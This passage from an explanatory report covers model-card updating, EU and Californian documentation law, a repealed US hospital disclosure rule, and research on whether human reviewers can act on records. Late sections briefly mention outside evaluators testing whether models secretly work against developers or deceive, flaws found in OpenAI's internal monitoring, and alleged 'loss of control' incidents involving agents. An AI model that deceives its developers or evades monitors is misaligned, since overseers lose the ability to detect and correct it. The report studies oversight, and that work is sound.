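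Developers can also satisfy a release check without improving the card. According to Winecoff and Bogen, people who are short of time sometimes reuse text from existing documents, even when it describes a different system. An automated check can confirm that the text changed, but not that it is true. The shop might get better results if developers had to answer a specific question, such as whether the agent can now do anything without staff involvement that it could not do when it was last approved.

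### What the laboratories do after release

OpenAI often publishes addenda to its system cards. On 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5 in ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress, and on 27 October it published an addendum comparing the new version with the one from August. It had not announced the GPT-4o update that April, so this was a clear improvement, but users still had a changed model under the same name for 24 days before the comparison came out. OpenAI also edits existing cards. For example, it added its warning about the limits of monitoring to the GPT-6 Astra card.

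Anthropic has included dated changelogs in several system cards, such as the one for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so readers can see what the company corrected without comparing two long files. Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives the date of each card's last update, but readers with only that date would need to have kept the old copy to learn what changed.

Corrections like these mostly fix the record of tests done around the time of release. Anthropic's Risk Reports address the possibility that the argument for a model's safety will weaken later. The company publishes them every three to six months under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Each report explains how the models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards fit together, and assesses the overall risk. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model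 between reports, it has to discuss how that model affects the latest assessment.

A fixed schedule requires someone to review the report even if no release prompts it, but the report can still go out of date between revisions. By the earlier calculation for model cards, if five changes a year affected the assessment, a report revised every six months would be fully current only about 37 per cent of the time. Anthropic also writes the reports about its own models, although the policy provides for outside review in some circumstances.

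A Risk Report would be of limited use to the furniture shop because it concentrates on catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or sabotage by the model. A refund agent that cancels too many orders is a far less serious problem.

### What EU and Californian law requires

Article 11 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation before a system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. This requirement won't apply before December 2027. The documentation must include the system's version, intended purpose, test results and relevant changes over the system's life. The Act sets no fixed interval for revision. Authorities and notified bodies can examine the documentation, while deployers receive separate instructions for use.

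Article 53 has covered general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must keep two sets of documentation up to date, one that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request and one for companies that build the model into their own systems. Free and open-source models are exempt from both unless they pose a systemic risk.

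The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, collects most of this in a Model Documentation Form. The form covers the model's properties, distribution, uses, training, data and energy consumption, and marks who should receive each item. Companies that sign this part of the code promise to update the form when relevant information changes, including when they release a new version of the same model. They also keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market, so an investigator could check what it said on the day a customer relied on it. A company like the furniture shop, which builds on a rented model, can ask the supplier for further information and should normally receive it within 14 days.

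California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The report must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and any part outside evaluators played in them. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a model card or system card.

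| Duty | What triggers an update | Who sees the document | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11, high-risk systems | The documentation no longer being up to date | Authorities and notified bodies | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, normally whichever is higher |
| Article 53, general-purpose models | The same; the code of practice specifically mentions new versions | Authorities on request, and companies that build on the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
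| SB 53, frontier models | A new or substantially modified model | The public | $1 million per violation, for large developers |

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so a developer could argue that an update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 was too small to count, even if the model was large enough to be covered. The Californian law also does not require new documentation when a benchmark is discredited, because the developer has deployed nothing new. The EU's wording is broader because it covers documentation that becomes outdated for any reason, but the public cannot check whether a company has complied.

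Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and there appears to be no public record of a penalty for outdated documentation under either law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published framework called for. OpenAI disputed this. The group could make the complaint only because the framework was public, though the complaint concerned OpenAI's conduct rather than an outdated model card.

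### The American experiment with model cards in hospitals

US health regulators required something close to a model card for predictive software, then decided to abolish the requirement less than two years after it took effect. The agency in charge, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic record systems. In 2024, 99 per cent of hospitals and 91 per cent of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

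HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) sets out the original requirement. By 31 December 2024, developers had to provide "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as the developer, funding source, intended use, out-of-scope uses, training and test data, and release and revision dates. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software, and Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* adds that it had to be complete and up to date. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement applied to tools that developers supplied as part of certified software. It therefore did not cover every algorithm in a hospital.

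ONC at first promoted the new information to clinicians. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged them to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" It also suggested that the information would help clinicians comply with other federal rules, including a ban on discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care.

In December 2025, under a new administration, ONC proposed removing the requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, and that the change fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal covered much more than AI and drew over 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association wanted to keep the requirement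 as it was.

ONC published the final rule in October 2026. It had planned to abolish 34 of its 60 certification criteria and abolished only 14, but it kept its plan to remove the model card requirements. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* lists the removed requirements, which cover the source attributes, users' ability to see and modify them, and the management of risks from predictive tools. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026. ONC justified them by citing developers' reports that most clinical users had not engaged with the information.

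That finding is plausible, because a nurse responding to a sepsis alert is unlikely to stop to read about training data. But the developers who reported it also bore the cost of producing the information, and clinical users may be the wrong group to count. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the official text of the criterion, describes a "limited set of identified users" who choose which predictive tools to switch on. If three people on a hospital committee read the description and reject a bad tool, the document has served its purpose, even if thousands of clinicians never open it. The rule had also been in force for only a year when ONC proposed to end it, which gave hospitals little time to start using the information in purchasing decisions.

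*HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), a Legal 500 alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI tools themselves. ONC answered the broader complaint about shifting costs by saying that customers were probably already paying for the removed functions in the price of their software. But the alert points out that ONC's own analysis assumed developers would invest their savings in new technology rather than reduce prices. Hospitals could therefore pay the same and do more of the vetting themselves.

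Developers may keep providing the information voluntarily, and a hospital can demand it in a contract. A large hospital group is more likely to get such a clause than a rural clinic. ONC has said that it may address AI oversight again in a later rule, but it has not committed to new disclosure requirements.

### Do people read documentation or act on it?

The argument over the hospital rule lacked evidence about who uses documentation and what they do with it. Winecoff and Bogen found the same shortage across AI generally. They found little research directly linking documentation to better governance, and most of the proposed schemes they reviewed had not been tested with practitioners.

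The existing studies suggest that many practitioners read the documents briefly and then ask a colleague. This can work well within one company, because the documents help them ask better questions. It works badly when the model comes from a supplier. The shop's head of risk can ask her own developers what the agent does, but she probably can't contact the people who trained the model, so gaps in the model card matter more to her.

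In one experiment that Winecoff and Bogen describe, practitioners who received documentation about a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those who received none often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a concrete plan. The documentation seems to have served mainly as a reminder, and a few good questions before approval might do much the same with less work.

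Updating documentation more often does not help readers who do not understand it. In another study, a significant proportion of non-technical practitioners who used documentation to assess a model's risks could not correctly identify what the model was for.

Weak incentives partly explain the poor quality of documentation. Practitioners told researchers that writing it does little to help them get promoted, and that organisations seldom make it a priority unless a regulator or client demands it. If this holds in health care, documentation for hospital tools will probably get worse after December 2026, except where customers insist on it.

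Constant revision could make these problems worse by producing long documents that nobody reads. Suppose the shop's supplier reissues a 200-page system card every month, and the head of risk needs two minutes a page. She would spend 80 hours a year reading it, mostly on text she has seen before. A one-page list of changes each month would take her 24 minutes a year.

A company can update its model cards often and still keep the reading short if it separates the current card, the list of changes and the archive. Winecoff and Bogen found some support for interactive documents, in which readers open only the details they need, although a badly organised one can overwhelm them. Separate documents for engineers, lawyers and managers may suit each group better, but people can lose track of which version is authoritative. Generating all of them from one set of records would reduce that risk.

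Someone still has to choose what goes in a short list of changes, and developers may leave out the change that matters most to a particular reviewer. The head of risk could make part of that choice herself by writing down, when she approves the agent in March, the facts her approval depends on, such as "a member of staff confirms every refund" and "the agent does not answer complaints about injuries". Developers would then have to bring her any change that made one of these statements false, however small it looked to them. She would still miss problems she had not thought to write down. For example, a school that approved ChatGPT in early April 2025 would probably not have listed "the model does not flatter pupils" among its conditions.

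## Are poor records the cause, or lack of time, skill and authority?

Joined logs, clearer dashboards and up-to-date model cards rest on the same argument. Reviewers of AI systems often fail, and in many cases the information they needed existed, but in scattered, unreadable or outdated records. So, the argument goes, better records would have let them succeed.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Suppose the furniture shop's supervisor receives a perfect trace showing that the agent cancels whole orders. She may still misread it, have forty other cases to close that afternoon, or lack permission to switch the agent off. Better records would have saved the customer's desk order only if she also had the skill, time and authority to act on them.

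Suppose a reviewer finds the facts she needs half the time, interprets them correctly half the time and can act on them half the time, and these chances are independent. She then succeeds in 12.5 per cent of cases. Perfect records would double that to 25 per cent, and so would perfect authority. Poor records would therefore be one cause of her failures, but she would still fail in three cases out of four if the company fixed only the records.

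### Can people do what the rules ask?

The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. In those seven, involvement is meaningful when the reviewer is free to overrule the software, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information herself. Green argues that these conditions either don't improve decisions or are extremely hard to meet.

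American judges can overrule software that predicts whether a defendant is a risk if released before trial. They often do, usually to detain people the software would have released, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted a face-recognition system too much. They judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

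Warnings about a tool's limits may not help much either. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided the score came with a list of concerns about the tool. The list resembles the section on limits in a model card. Green thinks it leaves judges with conflicting guidance, because the court also praised such tools for their accuracy. But his evidence is about how judges use risk scores in general, not the effect of this list.

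The underlying problem, long known in automation research, is that an agency adopts software because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the software's mistakes. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one, and Green notes that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child-welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. He also calls it an "open empirical question" how far better design could improve oversight. The studies he cites date from 2021 or earlier and mostly concern predictions and scores, so they provide little direct evidence about agents.

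Green also limits his argument to judgements that people make at the moment the software produces a decision. The shop's investigator can look up whether the agent cancelled the desk, while a judge has to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green's evidence is therefore most worrying for operators, who must decide quickly and under uncertainty, and weaker against the claim that good logs help investigators.

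### Seeing a fault without the power to correct it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) challenge the common belief that observing a system produces insight, and that insight produces the knowledge needed to govern it. They set out ten limits to this belief, several of which apply to records.

Most importantly, seeing a problem may not give people the power to fix it. Companies that trade in personal data have so far withstood calls for transparency, partly because data often can't be traced to its source once it has entered the market. Ananny and Crawford warn that the public may become more cynical when exposed wrongdoing continues. Transparency can also shift the work of oversight onto individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters. An organisation that has to disclose its records can release so many that the damaging ones are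 hard to find.

They suggest studying how people, software and institutions affect one another, rather than looking only inside the software. At the furniture shop, a reviewer would ask why the agent chose "cancel order" and why nobody had to consult the head of risk in June before letting the agent pay refunds.

Authority can be missing even where a company has formally assigned a reviewer. Jorgensen and colleagues sorted their 20 AI systems by whether a person could affect the final output. The categories range from systems whose output is final to those where a person leads the work and may use the AI's output as one part of it. In between, a person approves every output or reviews only some cases. The paper illustrates reviewing only some cases with an imaginary media platform that automatically deletes posts its software flags with high confidence and sends doubtful ones to a moderator.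 Even with excellent records and full authority over the posts she receives, the moderator could be unable to correct mistaken automatic deletions.

### Mistakes with the facts on the screen

Newer experiments with agents support part of Green's case. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, most testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Missing records or authority can't explain this, because the command was on the screen and the testers were free to refuse it, so inattention is a likelier cause.

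The experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to estimating how much of the failure is due to poor records. Volunteers mistakenly approved about 56 per cent fewer harmful requests with the fullest approval prompt than with the short description. The remaining 44 per cent of mistaken approvals happened even though the facts were available and every volunteer had the power to refuse. This split is rough, but it suggests that poor records can be a major cause of failure, though not the only one.

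These causes are harder to separate in real incidents. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders advised that the agents' run could continue, which may have been due to missing information, poor judgement or both.

### What authority can't do without records

These objections narrow the case for records but don't defeat it. Authority is of little use to someone who can't find out what happened. If the shop's supervisor can switch the agent off but sees only its transcript, she may stop it when the payment system is at fault. If she stops it at every alarm, the shop loses sales and her manager will probably take the switch away. Records can also help people without formal power influence decisions, because a manager is more likely to listen to an engineer who can show him a record of 200 cancelled desks.

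Good records also show when someone did not act. If a log shows that a manager opened an alert at 9:10 and let the agent run until 14:00, the owners can ask him why. Without the log, he can say that nobody told him.

Blame for a failure tends to fall on whoever was closest to it. Green describes the first known American arrest caused by a faulty face-recognition match, in Detroit. The police chief and the companies that made the system both blamed the police investigation. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's data showed that officers used it almost exclusively on Black suspects. These facts allowed Green to argue that the people who had bought and deployed the system were mainly responsible, but did not force the department to give it up.

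Green's remedy also depends on documents. He wants agencies to justify in writing using an algorithm in important decisions, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to win public approval before they start. He objects to making a frontline reviewer the main safeguard, and better records for the institution that chose the system would be compatible with that objection.

Records can show that someone failed to act only to people who are allowed to read them. If the people who failed to act also control access to the records, even a complete log may change nothing.

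### Who may look, and who may stop?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with "employee-level" access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets.

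Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

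OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo has four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

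| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
| Publishing findings | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
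| Disputed redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

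In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations assessing OpenAI seem able to talk to employees and that none can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for these assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

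Investigators especially need access to staff to tell whether a failure came from missing information or poor judgement. A full set of agent transcripts could show what the agents did on 27 June, but not why the responders let them continue. If the responders wrote down their reasons, it was probably in messages to one another. Otherwise, someone would have to ask them. The Decoder lists staff interviews among the kinds of access METR wants for incident investigations, and METR later proposed that companies allow these interviews to be held in private.

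Employees also have to feel safe enough to answer. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

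The evaluators face the same shortage of time as other reviewers. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who expects a team of six to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Krell points out that banks get larger teams with rotating staff. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour. Nothing in the reported terms lets METR or Apollo pause a training run or block a release, so their main power is to publish.

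Even that power depends partly on the goodwill of AI companies. METR's need for good relations with them influenced its report on the Hugging Face attack, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims.

The results so far don't show what embedding adds. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it had already been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year. On 22 October it published the results of a separate three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities. So two outsiders with decent access can find faults quickly, but the company still decides whether to fix them.

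Governments and courts have stronger powers than evaluators. A court can compel a company to produce records and to change what it does. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of its November announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### How to separate the explanations

OpenAI's experience since July probably won't settle the question. The company expanded its monitoring and clarified who could pause a run as part of the same plan, so if serious incidents become rarer, nobody will know which change caused the decline.

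Reid and colleagues propose a more direct test of records, in which reviewers reconstruct completed workflows and the company measures their accuracy, the time they take and the handoffs they miss. The shop could choose 40 past refunds whose history it has already established. Reviewers would explain a random 20 using the ordinary logs and the rest using all the relevant entries, arranged in order. If they explained 12 correctly with the ordinary logs and 18 with the ordered entries, scattered records would account for roughly six of the eight failures with ordinary logs. The other two would have some other cause, such as lack of skill.

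A company can run this fairly cheap test before anything goes wrong, but it measures only whether reviewers can work out what happened. To learn whether they would also prevent harm, researchers could run a trial that varies records and authority independently.

Each participant would supervise an agent in a copy of the shop's systems, and a few of the runs would contain a planted fault. Half the participants, chosen at random, would get separate logs and an outdated model card, and the rest would get a joined trace and a current card. Half of each group could stop the agent themselves, while the others would have to ask a manager who followed the company's usual rules. The researchers would record whether participants identified the fault, whether the agent stopped in time, and how often participants interrupted a healthy run. Without that last measure, someone who stopped every run would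 get a perfect score.

The table gives invented results for four possible explanations, as the share of faulty runs stopped in time.

| Main obstacle | Poor records, must ask | Good records, must ask | Poor records, can stop | Good records, can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Authority | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Records and authority together | 20% | 25% | 25% | 60% |
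| Skill or time | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If oversight needs both good records and the authority to act on them, improving either one alone will seem to do almost nothing. A company that improved only its logs might wrongly conclude that logs don't matter.

Knowing whether participants identified the fault would help explain the remaining failures. Participants who understood the fault but could not persuade the manager lacked authority, while those who understood it and could stop the agent but did nothing may have lacked confidence or willingness. If participants with good records still did not understand the fault, the researchers could give one new group more time and another a correct written account of events. If more time improved the results, that would point to workload. If people given the correct account still could not tell whether to stop the agent, the problem would be skill.

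Such a trial would have to be larger than most existing studies. If each participant supervised one faulty run, researchers would need about 160 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that better records raised the average success rate from 20 to 40 per cent. They would need roughly 630 to have the same chance of detecting that better records helped by 20 percentage points more when people could stop the agent themselves than when they could not.

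Volunteers also don't risk their jobs when they interrupt a profitable system. Researchers could deduct money for mistaken stops, but that would put much less pressure on volunteers than an angry manager puts on staff. A company could get more realistic results from unannounced drills with its own staff, provided that the planted faults were too rare for staff to expect and that the agent could not harm real customers.

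If more time, training and authority all failed to help, the shop would have to improve the agent or stop using it. Green recommends the same for any algorithm that officials trust only if people frequently overrule it.
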